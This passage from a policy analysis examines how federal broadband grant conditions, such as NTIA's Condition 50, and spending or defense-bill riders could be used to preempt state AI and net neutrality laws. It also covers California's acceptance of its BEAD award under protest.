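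An agency has a stronger legal case when it uses a policy as one factor in a competition for grants. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department give extra points to applicants for community-policing grants if they focused on illegal immigration and promised to cooperate with federal agents. Los Angeles could have applied with a different focus and still won. A few months later, the same court ruled against the department's terms for the Byrne formula grants.

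The AI order contemplates a stricter condition than extra points, under which a state that refused to suspend its AI law could not receive the grant at all. This condition would also be difficult to carry out, because the applicant for a highway or disaster grant is often a state agency that cannot promise what the attorney general will do. The promise would last only for the grant's performance period, so a state with a two-year grant could resume enforcement after two years.

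There is no public sign that any agency has written an AI term into a discretionary grant. The order told agencies to assess their programs and determine whether they could add such terms, but it did not require them to add any and set no deadline for the assessment.

### The missing guidance

Lutnick told a Senate hearing on February 10, 2026, a month before his deadlines, that sending the leftover money back to the Treasury was "not the plan". States would decide how to use it, according to MeriTalk, and Lutnick promised to "hew exactly to the statute". But Fierce Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick blasts SpaceX’s proposed BEAD rider* reported that he did not address whether the AI order would affect payments. His promise does not settle that question, because the administration claims that the statute allows the AI condition.

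Neither the guidance on BEAD nor the guidance on onerous state laws had come out by March 11. Broadband Breakfast's *Little Talk of BEAD at Lutnick’s House Hearing* (2026) reported that Lutnick told senators on April 22 that he was aiming to finish the BEAD guidance "over the next two months", but did not repeat that goal to a House committee the next day. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that on June 30 Roth promised the guidance "this summer".

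NTIA issued something much narrower on September 3. States can use some of the leftover money to connect places that were ineligible in the previous round but still lack service (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). NTIA left other uses for "subsequent guidance", which will also have to identify the states that cannot receive money because of their AI laws.

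The September notice appears to let states with AI laws take part in the new round. That fits the wording of Trump's order, which bars those states from non-deployment funds, because the new round pays for construction. It also gives NTIA a way to use part of the money without having to defend an AI condition in court.

The rest will probably have to wait until well into 2027. NTIA said it would address other uses once it had a better idea of what the new round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). NTIA's schedule allows up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 days for bidding and 90 days for federal review, so the process could run until early June 2027, counting from September 3. Researchers at New York Law School estimate that the round will cost about $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, depending on which locations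 qualify. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $16 billion for the AI condition to affect.

On September 30, three Democratic senators, two Republicans and an independent objected to the delay and pressed Lutnick and Roth for the guidance, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The Republicans were Susan Collins of Maine, who had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, whose state's plan had shrunk by nearly two-thirds.

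NTIA's BEAD awards include a condition on state broadband rules such as net neutrality, and advocacy groups urged California to refuse $1.4 billion because of the awards' effect on state regulation, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). NTIA has not tried to set a similar condition on state AI laws.

Commerce does not appear to have published its list of onerous laws, and no state appears to have sued over the order's funding provisions. State attorneys general were preparing a challenge in January 2026, according to McGrail. Without a list or a notice, a state would have trouble showing a loss. The Ninth Circuit let San Francisco sue in 2017 before it had lost any grants, because the threat made it hard for the city to plan its budget, but a BEAD case would have to be filed in Washington, D.C., outside that circuit.

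The delay helps the administration because no judge can strike down a condition that does not yet exist, and states still have to consider the threat when they write AI bills. Even so, states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier AI law the following month, while it was still waiting for NTIA's guidance on its share of the non-deployment funds.

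## Have broadband grants already displaced state technology laws?

NTIA has already used BEAD grants against state broadband laws. Since November 2025 it has required every state that takes the money to stop enforcing price and net neutrality rules against the internet providers that the grants fund. Net neutrality rules forbid providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps, or charging for faster treatment. California, which passed the country's strongest net neutrality law in 2018, accepted the money in November 2026 while disputing that condition. The dispute is the closest available test of how an AI condition might work because it involves the same agency and grants.

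### Condition 50

Arielle Roth, who heads NTIA, announced the policy on October 28, 2025, in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Three weeks later, NTIA added it to BEAD's award terms as what is now known as Condition 50.

NTIA (2025) requires each state to promise not to enforce any law, regulation, order or contract requirement that "directly or indirectly regulates the rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband service. The promise also covers net neutrality, "other utility-style rules", and open access rules, which require network owners to let competitors use their lines.

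The promise protects a provider and its affiliates everywhere they operate in the state. If Comcast wins money to connect a few hundred rural homes, California can no longer enforce these rules for Comcast's customers in San Francisco. NTIA reasoned that rules outside the funded areas would still raise a company's costs, which could lead it to abandon its rural project or charge all its customers more.

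The promise in Condition 50 lasts as long as a provider has any BEAD project under way or in its "federal interest period", which ends ten years after the year the project closes. A project that closes in 2027 protects its provider until the end of 2037. Companies generally have four years to build, so one that closes its last project in 2030 would be protected until the end of 2040, about 14 years after California accepted the money. Critics usually say the condition lasts 14 years, but that figure does not appear in the terms.

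Each state must also copy the promise word for word into its contract with every provider. The clause commits the state's agencies and "subdivision[s]", which include its cities and counties. NTIA's May 2026 notice to providers, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), called this "an enforceable contractual right". It told companies not to sign a contract without the clause and to report any state that changed it. It also warned that a state that left the clause out would put its award at risk.

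The Senate's AI moratorium never settled whether a company could enforce a promise in a grant it was not a party to. The copied clause avoids that problem. A provider with Condition 50 in its contract could ask a court to hold the state to a promise made directly to the provider, without having to argue that the grant preempts state law.

### The rate-regulation provision

Congress did not mention state net neutrality or price rules in the BEAD statute, so NTIA relies on two general provisions. One lets it issue whatever guidance is necessary to ensure that projects proceed in a "timely and effective manner". NTIA argues that state rules deter investment and raise costs, and cites a study of developed countries that found less investment in fiber networks where net neutrality rules applied.

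Under the other provision, nothing in the statute authorizes NTIA "to regulate the rates charged for broadband service". NTIA concludes that letting states regulate prices would contradict Congress's intent, because states would be doing what the agency itself may not do.

This argument is weak because the provision limits NTIA and does not mention the states. Congress often denies a power to a federal agency while leaving states free to use it. Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* quotes a passage from Roth's speech in which she described the law as one that "explicitly prohibits regulating the rates charged for broadband service", without saying whom it prohibits. Congress also required every funded provider to offer a low-cost plan, so it did not want to leave prices entirely to the market. The critics have the better reading,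 because NTIA is using a limit on its own power to justify controlling what states do.

The argument about timely and effective projects is stronger. A price cap reduces what a company can earn from a network, so the company may ask for a larger grant or not bid at all. Condition 50 is therefore much more closely connected to broadband grants than a condition on AI laws would be.

NTIA's evidence still does not support the full scope of Condition 50. Companies applied in California's first round in April and May 2025, when the state's net neutrality law was already in force and Condition 50 did not yet exist, although NTIA later made the state run another round. The study of fiber investment also provides little evidence about satellite and fixed wireless service, which 47 percent of California's funded locations will get, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026).

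States could also argue, as they could against an AI condition, that Congress never clearly gave NTIA this power. But they would face the same narrow court review.

### The 2025 affordability bill

New York's Affordable Broadband Act, which caps what low-income households pay for internet service, took effect in January 2025 after internet providers failed to stop it in court. Legislators in several other states introduced similar bills. In California, Assemblymember Tasha Boerner proposed requiring providers to offer low-income households a low-cost plan.

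Boerner withdrew the bill that summer. She said NTIA officials had told her in June that passing it would endanger California's $1.86 billion BEAD allocation. She told the news site Ars Technica that "there were hints at what would happen", according to Community Networks' *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains*. NTIA published its guidance on state price rules only after she dropped the bill.

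The main evidence that the warning killed the bill is Boerner's own account. Internet providers oppose price mandates, so the bill might have failed without federal pressure. But NTIA soon adopted in writing the position she described, which makes her account credible.

California would have had a weak coercion claim. It spends more than $300 billion a year, so its whole BEAD allocation was about 0.6 percent of one year's budget, close to the share of its budget South Dakota risked in *Dole*. Boerner also had nothing to challenge in court, because NTIA had not yet written the rule.

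### California's decision in 2026

NTIA approved California's construction plan in July 2026 and on August 31 issued an award of $1,415,047,585 to connect 270,571 homes and businesses. The state had until November 1 to accept. The award left out $449 million of California's allocation, the state's share of the non-deployment funds. The AI eligibility rule in Trump's executive order would apply to that money.

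In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026), Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick wrote that five large companies were due to receive about 69 percent of the award: Comcast ($400 million), AT&T ($331 million), Verizon and its subsidiary Frontier ($173 million), Amazon's satellite service ($55 million) and SpaceX's Starlink ($22 million). Because Condition 50 applies statewide, she wrote, these awards would protect three of California's four major home internet providers and two of its three major wireless carriers.

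She counted three kinds of state rules at risk:

- Net neutrality. When California's law became enforceable, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps.
- Affordability. In January 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates utilities and runs the state's BEAD program, approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier on the condition that it offer low-income customers a $20 monthly plan. About 5.8 million households qualify.
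- Public safety. A 2019 law stops mobile companies from slowing first responders' connections in emergencies. Verizon had done this to firefighters during a huge wildfire in 2018.

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes Condition 50, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than 11 times the grant. If all 5.8 million households took Verizon's plan and saved $30 a month, the most van Schewick thought they could save, the total would be about $2.1 billion a year. Many would never sign up, so the real loss would be much smaller, but it could still exceed the grant over 14 years.

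### Should California have sued first?

Van Schewick urged Governor Gavin Newsom to challenge Condition 50 in court before accepting the award. She argued that broadband rules work mostly by threat, because companies obey them when they expect the state to enforce them. A state that accepts the award before suing gives up that threat while its lawsuit is pending. On October 21, the consumer group The Utility Reform Network and its allies also urged the state not to take the money unless NTIA removed Condition 50 (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*).

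Suing before signing might also have kept the case out of the Court of Federal Claims, where a state could find it harder to get a condition set aside because that court mainly awards money. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that claims for money owed under a grant agreement belong in that court.

The obvious risk was missing the deadline, because California would have needed a court order or an extension from NTIA by November 1, and the BEAD statute sends a state's unused money to other states. The state had also spent years preparing more than 80 projects. On September 17 the CPUC voted unanimously to let its staff sign the award (Neenan, 2026, *CPUC Finalizes California's BEAD Plan*). Harold Feld of Public Knowledge responded that Newsom could still tell the commission to wait (Johnson, 2026, *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*).

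California was the last state to accept its broadband award. Newsom said he took the money to close the digital divide, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026).

### Accepting under protest

The CPUC accepted the award in a letter dated November 2, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), but reserved its right to challenge the terms. The commission wrote that it could not waive its duties under state law or make promises for other California enforcement authorities, and that it would sign contracts with providers if and when the disagreements were resolved. Neenan reported that the commission also called the terms vague in the letter and denied that they override state law.

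An NTIA spokesperson replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement". Van Schewick told Ars Technica that the letter preserved California's legal arguments but did not change the terms.

No court appears to have decided what happens when a state accepts a federal grant while disputing one of its conditions in this way. Under ordinary contract law, someone who accepts an offer while complaining about it has still accepted it, but accepting only if the other side changes the terms is a counteroffer. The CPUC's letter has features of both, because the CPUC accepted the award outright but made its contracts with providers depend on settling the dispute. If the letter was a counteroffer, NTIA has rejected it and California has no right to the money. A court would more likely treat the letter as an acceptance, which would leave Condition 50 in the agreement.

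The letter mainly helps California argue that NTIA exceeded the BEAD statute, because the government can't claim that the state dropped that argument. California would have kept its constitutional arguments without the letter, since *Landor* preserves them even for a state that has agreed to the terms. The letter could hurt California's claim that it lacked clear notice, because the state plainly knew about Condition 50 before it accepted.

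The argument that states lacked clear notice is weak for net neutrality, which NTIA named and defined, and stronger for other rules. NTIA justified Condition 50 as a response to laws that "specifically target broadband", but the promise itself also covers laws that regulate broadband "indirectly". California wants to keep enforcing its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require a phone company to serve anyone in its territory who asks (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). When the same company sells phone and broadband service, a state could not easily tell from the text whether such a rule indirectly regulates broadband.

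The CPUC's best argument may be that it had no power to make the promise. In *Home Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Los Angeles* (1908), a phone company claimed that the city had agreed by contract not to change the company's rates. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may let a city make such a promise for a limited time, but only if the legislature clearly authorizes it, and found that Los Angeles lacked that authority. Unless California's legislature clearly authorized the CPUC to suspend the net neutrality law, a provider could lose a lawsuit over the contract clause for the same reason. NTIA could still end the award.

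In practice, the delay in signing contracts is the most important part of the letter. Until the CPUC signs a contract containing the clause, a provider has no contractual right to enforce. But providers cannot draw on the money until then either, so much of the harm from a long standoff would fall on rural households.

### Other states

New York took a similar position without a formal protest. On April 27, 2026, Governor Hochul promoted both BEAD and the Affordable Broadband Act (ABA). NTIA appears to have begun sending its notice to providers within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026). The state's broadband office said in May that it had not yet signed contracts with providers, and that every provider had to follow state law, "including the ABA".

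Other states with net neutrality laws had already had their plans approved by then. Some states adopted NTIA's terms. A contract template that the Arizona Commerce Authority (2026) prepared in June refers to the November 2025 terms and any later updates. No state appears to have refused the money over Condition 50, and no court had ruled on the condition by early November 2026.

### The 2022 rules

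The Biden administration had also used BEAD to influence state policy. NTIA's 2022 rules encouraged states to waive laws that kept cities and other public bodies from running broadband networks. A state that refused had to list those laws and explain how it would apply them. The rules had some basis in the statute, which bars states from excluding local governments from the grants.

Under the same rules, NTIA also pressed states on prices. Congress had required a low-cost plan but had not set a price. NTIA reviewed each state's definition of the plan and offered $30 a month as a model. It also required states to plan for affordable service for middle-class families. Republicans in Congress accused the agency of violating the rate-regulation provision, which NTIA now cites against state price rules.

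The 2022 rules included a form of net neutrality, barring providers from imposing data caps or "unjust or unreasonable network management practices" on funded networks. NTIA removed all these requirements in June 2025. The proposed version of CPUC's *Decision Modifying Decisions 24-05-029 and 24-09-050* (2025) explained that NTIA kept a model low-cost plan without a price and forbade states to set one. It also noted that companies would still have to obey California law, but Condition 50 contradicted this four months later.

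Condition 50 goes further than the 2022 rules. It covers a provider's whole business in the state, while the earlier price and data-cap rules covered only networks that BEAD funded. In 2022, a state could also keep its limits on public broadband and still receive its grant, but under Condition 50 a state that openly keeps enforcing its net neutrality law risks losing its award. But a Democratic administration had already used BEAD to press for state policies that Congress had not required, and a future one could try the same with AI, for example by favoring states that adopt safety rules.

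### What an AI condition could copy

Boerner's bill suggests that an AI condition could change state policy before the condition is written. She withdrew the bill after a warning that no court could review, about five months before NTIA wrote Condition 50. A legislator who gets a similar warning about an AI bill may quietly drop it or never introduce it, so nobody could count the bills lost this way. The threat does not stop every bill, as Illinois's frontier AI law shows.

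California's acceptance weakens the prediction, made during the 2025 moratorium fight, that large states would refuse the money. California took a grant worth less than half of one percent of its annual spending even though the terms targeted one of its best-known laws, but it did not agree to give up that law. States might therefore respond to an AI condition the same way, by taking the money, denying that the condition binds them and waiting to be challenged. But California would have less reason to accept an AI condition, because its $449 million in non-deployment funds is less than a third of the construction award.

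The contract clause is the feature that would matter most to AI companies. States dropped their motorcycle helmet laws when the federal penalties ended, and a president who opposed Condition 50 could likewise stop enforcing it in 2029. But the providers' contracts would remain, and a state would probably need each company's consent to change them. A moratorium written into contracts could therefore protect companies long after the administration that demanded it left office.

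NTIA could not easily give most AI developers such contracts, because they do not build broadband networks and so have no BEAD contracts with states. Amazon and SpaceX are exceptions. They receive BEAD money and develop AI, so a clause that protected a provider's "affiliates" from state AI laws could cover their models. Cruz's 2025 text would have let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. If Congress revived that idea, every company that won a contract to build a data center could also receive a promise that the state would not enforce its AI laws against it.

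## Could an annual spending bill or the defense bill carry preemption?

NTIA could press states over net neutrality without asking Congress because it already had grants to hand out. A member of Congress who wants to override state AI laws can try to attach a rider to one of the bills Congress writes every year. The usual candidates are the twelve regular spending bills, which fund federal agencies, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy.

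Many riders only bar federal agencies from spending money on something. Such a rider cannot stop a state from enforcing its own law, but a rider that enacts new law can.

### Riders that only withhold money

*Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes a limitation as a provision that restricts the amount, purpose or availability of funds without changing existing law. It usually begins with "None of the funds". In January 2026, Representative Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, proposed a limitation in *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (Waters, 2026) that would have barred the use of money in that spending bill "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence".

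Waters's rider shows that a limitation's reach depends on the bill that carries it. She chose the bill that funds the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the White House staff, so the rider could have kept them from working on preemption. Trump had told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money and the Justice Department to sue states, but a different bill funds those departments.

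A limitation on federal funds would do almost nothing to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. A state attorney general who sues an AI developer pays the lawyers with state money, and no federal agency takes part in the case.

The best-known spending limitation on a subject that states also regulate protects state law. Since December 2014 Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their medical-marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had strictly complied with those laws. But the court warned that these people had still committed federal crimes. If Congress dropped the rider, prosecutors could charge them for what they did while it was in force, as long as the time limit for prosecution had not run out.

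Congress has also used a rider to block a technology throughout the country. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new treatment on people, and since December 2015 a rider has stopped the agency from acknowledging any application that involves a human embryo with heritable genetic changes. If the rider had only forbidden the FDA to review these applications, trials could have gone ahead, because a company can ordinarily begin a trial 30 days after the agency receives its application unless the agency objects. Congress therefore added that such an application would be treated as never received. That provision goes beyond withholding money because it changes the legal effect of a company's filing.

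The embryo rider works because researchers cannot legally proceed without the FDA's permission. A similar rider would work on AI only where a company needs an agency's approval, and no federal statute requires approval to release an AI model. Such a rider could stop a future federal licensing office from issuing licenses, but it would not affect California's and New York's rules.

A sponsor might instead try to bar an agency from paying grants to any state that enforces AI laws. That would be a funding condition written as a limitation, and states could challenge it on all the usual constitutional grounds. House precedents would also be an obstacle, because they treat a limitation as new law if it gives officials a duty they did not already have. Here, officials would have to examine every state's code and decide which laws regulate AI.

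Limitations normally lapse at the end of the fiscal year, although stopgap funding bills usually extend them for a few weeks or months. Supporters therefore have to persuade Congress to renew them every year. In 2019, for example, a House subcommittee left the embryo rider out of its draft spending bill, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

### Riders that change the law

Congress can also place ordinary legislation in a spending act. In November 2025 it used the agriculture spending act to narrow the federal definition of hemp, which would make many intoxicating hemp products illegal a year later. Representative James Comer of Kentucky then tried to block the change with a limitation. His *Amendment to H.R. 8646, as Reported* (Comer, 2026) would have barred agencies from using the next year's agriculture money to implement the new definition. The definition would have stayed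 in the U.S. Code, and drug-enforcement agents, whose funding comes from another bill, could still have relied on it.

A ban on enforcing state AI laws would have to resemble the hemp provision, because it would need to bind people who receive no money from the bill. Nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from putting such a ban in a spending act, but it would face the same objections under *Murphy v. NCAA* as it would in any other statute.

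A preemption provision in a spending bill would need more careful wording than usual. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills* (2010) explains that Congress can make a provision outlast the fiscal year with a word such as "hereafter". The 0.08 blood-alcohol penalty did this by naming later fiscal years. Courts also apply special presumptions to spending acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*. For example, if Congress attaches a proviso to a particular sum, judges usually apply it only to that sum. A sentence about state AI laws attached to a $10 million item for an AI office might therefore restrict only that $10 million.

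### The chamber rules and how Congress gets around them

Both chambers have rules meant to keep policy out of spending bills. House Rule XXI, clause 2, bars most appropriations bills from including provisions that change existing law. It also restricts spending that no earlier law authorized, according to the text on govinfo, the government's document site. Any member can object by raising a point of order, and if the chair agrees, the provision comes out without a vote on its merits.

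The majority party's leaders can remove this protection. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the House votes on a resolution, called a special rule, that sets the terms of debate. It needs only a simple majority, and it typically waives Rule XXI for the text that leaders want to protect. A 2026 draft rule published by House Rules Committee Democrats did this for two fiscal 2027 spending bills and allowed only listed amendments. Under such a rule, members could not use a point of order to remove a ban on state AI laws that leaders had put in the bill, and they could offer a competing amendment only if the Rules Committee had listed it.

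Senate Rule XVI restricts amendments that add legislation to a general appropriations bill. Under an exception in the Senate's precedents, published by the Government Publishing Office, a senator can argue that an amendment is germane to legislative language the House has already put in the bill. If the chair finds the argument at least possible, the Senate votes on whether the amendment is germane before the chair rules on the point of order. A House clause blocking state AI laws would therefore make it easier for senators to add their own language, including language that weakened the ban. Without House language to build on, a sponsor needs unanimous consent or a two-thirds vote to suspend the rule.

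Rule XVI governs amendments and does not cover a conference report, the final text that negotiators from both chambers write. Much of the legislation in spending acts enters at that stage, when members can only accept or reject the whole package. Leaders also remove provisions during those negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* lists more than a dozen provisions that negotiators dropped from three large spending packages.

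Neither rule applies to the defense bill, because it authorizes military programs but does not itself fund them. House amendments to it must be germane, but a special rule can waive that requirement too.

The Byrd rule applies only to reconciliation bills, so the sponsor of an AI rider on a spending or defense bill does not need a budget estimate, a grant program or a willing state, and could revive the flat ban that the House passed in May 2025. But the bill still needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Republicans cannot pass the rider on their own.

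### The internet tax ban

Congress has preempted state technology policy in a spending act before. The omnibus act of October 1998 combined eight overdue spending bills and included several internet laws. The House passed it 333–95 and the Senate 65–29.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, one of those statutes, is the closest precedent for an AI moratorium. For three years it barred states and localities from taxing the monthly fees customers pay for internet access, taxing the same online sale twice, or taxing online commerce more heavily than comparable offline sales. It did not create a federal tax to replace the state taxes. Congress set up a commission to study the subject during the pause, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations on the main questions.

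The ban began as a three-year measure, and Congress took more than 17 years to make it permanent:

| Date | Bill that carried the ban | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Omnibus spending act | October 2001 |
| November 2001 | Stand-alone act | November 2003 |
| December 2004 | Stand-alone act | November 2007 |
| October 2007 | Stand-alone act | November 2014 |
| September 2014 to December 2015 | Several spending acts | October 2016 |
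| February 2016 | Trade enforcement act | None |

The ban lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and again for 13 months from November 2003, and Congress made the 2004 renewal retroactive. Both lapses show that a temporary moratorium does not renew itself. But the overall record favors supporters of an AI moratorium, because Congress always restored the ban and never wrote the national tax policy that the pause had given it time to consider.

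The tax ban was also much easier for states to accept than an AI moratorium would be. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so, and seven still did when that exemption ended in June 2020. Cruz's moratorium would have suspended laws that states had already passed. The tax ban covered only a few kinds of tax, while the AI proposals covered rules on subjects from insurance to elections.

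Congress used the omnibus act to finish enacting a ban that nearly everyone already supported. The House had passed its own version in June 1998, and the Senate had approved one by 96 votes to 2 about two weeks before the omnibus.

### The children's privacy law

The same omnibus act contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission writes the detailed rules, and state attorneys general can sue under the federal law.

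COPPA displaced less state law than the tax ban did. It bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal treatment of the same conduct. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), children sued Google and several YouTube channels under state law for allegedly collecting their data without parental consent. The companies argued that COPPA barred the claims. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a state law that forbids what COPPA already forbids is not inconsistent with it.

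COPPA therefore shows that a spending act can carry a complete regulatory statute, with duties for private companies, an agency to enforce them and a preemption clause. Congress had time to prepare the statute. The Federal Trade Commission asked for legislation in June 1998, senators introduced a bill in July, and the Senate added the children's provisions to its version of the tax bill before the omnibus passed.

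### The 2025 attempt on the defense bill

Republican leaders had no such agreement when they returned to AI preemption in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News on November 17 that they were circulating language for the defense bill that would ban states from enforcing AI laws. The next day Trump endorsed the idea online, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Technology companies lobbied for it with the backing of David Sacks, the White House's AI chief.

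The defense bill was an attractive choice for carrying preemption because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most of the AI legislation Congress had enacted since late 2022 had gone through it. The 1,259-page fiscal 2026 bill includes a title on AI and other emerging technologies. It also restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, so a defense bill can regulate private companies as well as the Pentagon.

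Scalise's timing would also have spared senators another recorded vote on state AI laws. According to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the version it passed. Negotiators would have had to add it to the final compromise, which members could not amend. In July, by contrast, Blackburn had forced a separate vote on the moratorium.

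Nobody released a text, and MacKenzie noted that the sponsors had not disclosed how long the preemption would last or which laws it would cover. It was also unclear whether any federal rules would replace the state ones. Trump asked for "one Federal Standard", but Quinlan described Scalise's language as another ban on enforcement. The secrecy made it hard for opponents to attack particular clauses, but it also gave undecided members nothing to support and let critics assume the worst.

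Opponents objected before a text was released. Senator Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who had mocked the summer version, called the plan "a poison pill". The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the defense bill. It counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted that year. More than 290 state legislators wrote to Congress, according to ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, and unions and religious leaders sent their own letters.

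Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, overstated his case when he told Quinlan there was "no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". Trump had argued that state rules would help China catch up in AI, and a member of Congress could sincerely see that as a security question. But a law on chatbots for teenagers has little to do with military strength, and the members who had written the defense bill had no reason to risk the bill to block such a law.

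The plan had failed by early December. The Daily Signal reported that Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said it had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. On December 2 Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The committee released the final text the following Sunday without preemption. Trump signed his executive order four days later.

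Scalise explained the failure by calling preemption "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The defense bill already had a coalition that included many Democrats, and the final version passed the House 312–112 and the Senate 77–20. Those Democrats had little reason to accept a provision that nearly their whole party opposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that several Republican lawmakers and governors were also fiercely against it.

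Opponents of preemption also benefit from a custom among defense bill negotiators, who usually accept a provision on another committee's subject only if that committee's senior members from both parties agree. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles AI preemption, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had helped lead the July vote against the moratorium. Party leaders could have overruled the custom, but that would have started a fight over a bill they wanted to pass before Christmas.

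A supporter could fairly object that the episode tested a rushed proposal, not preemption itself. The public never saw the terms, and a version that included federal safety rules might have won over some Democrats. The failure is better evidence that putting preemption in a must-pass bill cannot win the votes its sponsors lack.

### The 2026 bills

Congress finished approving most fiscal 2026 spending in early February 2026, when the House passed a five-bill package by 217 votes to 214. The package included AI provisions, which *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes, but it did not override state AI laws.

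The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Armed Services Committee had approved its version 44–12 in June, according to MeriTalk. The defense bill would have failed if two supporters had switched sides, as would the February spending package. Leaders with margins that narrow could hardly risk a rider that divided their own members.

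No public effort like Scalise's appears to have been made by early December 2026 to put preemption in a 2026 defense or spending bill. Supporters of preemption have been working on stand-alone bills, which pair it with federal rules. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

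Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill for the most capable models. The bill would override state AI laws and require developers to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

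A deal among those three would be more like the 1998 tax ban than Scalise's plan was, because Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes and an actual federal rule would replace the state laws. Its sponsors could add it to a final spending or defense bill to save floor time. They would have reason to hurry, because any bill that Congress does not finish by early January 2027 dies, and a House with a Democratic majority would write the next one.

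## Which AI policies fit each route?

A budget bill that blocks state AI laws can hardly set federal AI rules as well. Under the Byrd rule, the bill can spend money, withhold it and set conditions for recipients, so it can pay states to stop enforcing their AI laws. It cannot require AI companies to publish safety plans or hire auditors. An ordinary bill can both block state laws and regulate companies, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the senators who provide the last few votes can demand federal protections in return.

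| Policy | Budget bill (simple majority) | Ordinary, spending or defense bill (60 votes) | Executive action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for states that pause their AI laws | Yes, with new money | Yes | Disputed |
| Flat ban on enforcing state AI laws | Probably not | Yes, if courts accept a ban with no federal rules behind it | No |
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports for AI companies | Almost certainly not | Yes | Very little without a new statute |
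| Tax credit only for developers that pass a safety audit | Probably | Yes | No |
| Grants for states that adopt AI safety laws | Probably, with new money | Yes | Disputed |

### Why a budget bill favors a freeze

The FRONTIER Act would fit poorly in a reconciliation bill. It would require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an outside audit every year. These duties would cost companies money but barely change what the Treasury spends or collects. The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day would raise revenue and so pass test A. But if companies paid the maximum fine for 100 days of violations every year, the total over ten years would be $1 billion, a tiny fraction of the budget effect of the minimum-wage increase that failed test D. A rule letting injured people sue developers would fit even worse, because the money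 would pass between private parties.

A majority could get closer to a safety rule through the tax code. Using the 2022 wage condition on energy tax credits as a model, Congress could offer a credit for building AI data centers only to developers that pass a safety audit. With a 5 percent credit, a developer that spent $10 billion would get $500 million, probably far more than the audit would cost. But taxpayers would be subsidizing some of the world's richest companies, and a developer that didn't want to be audited could turn down the credit.

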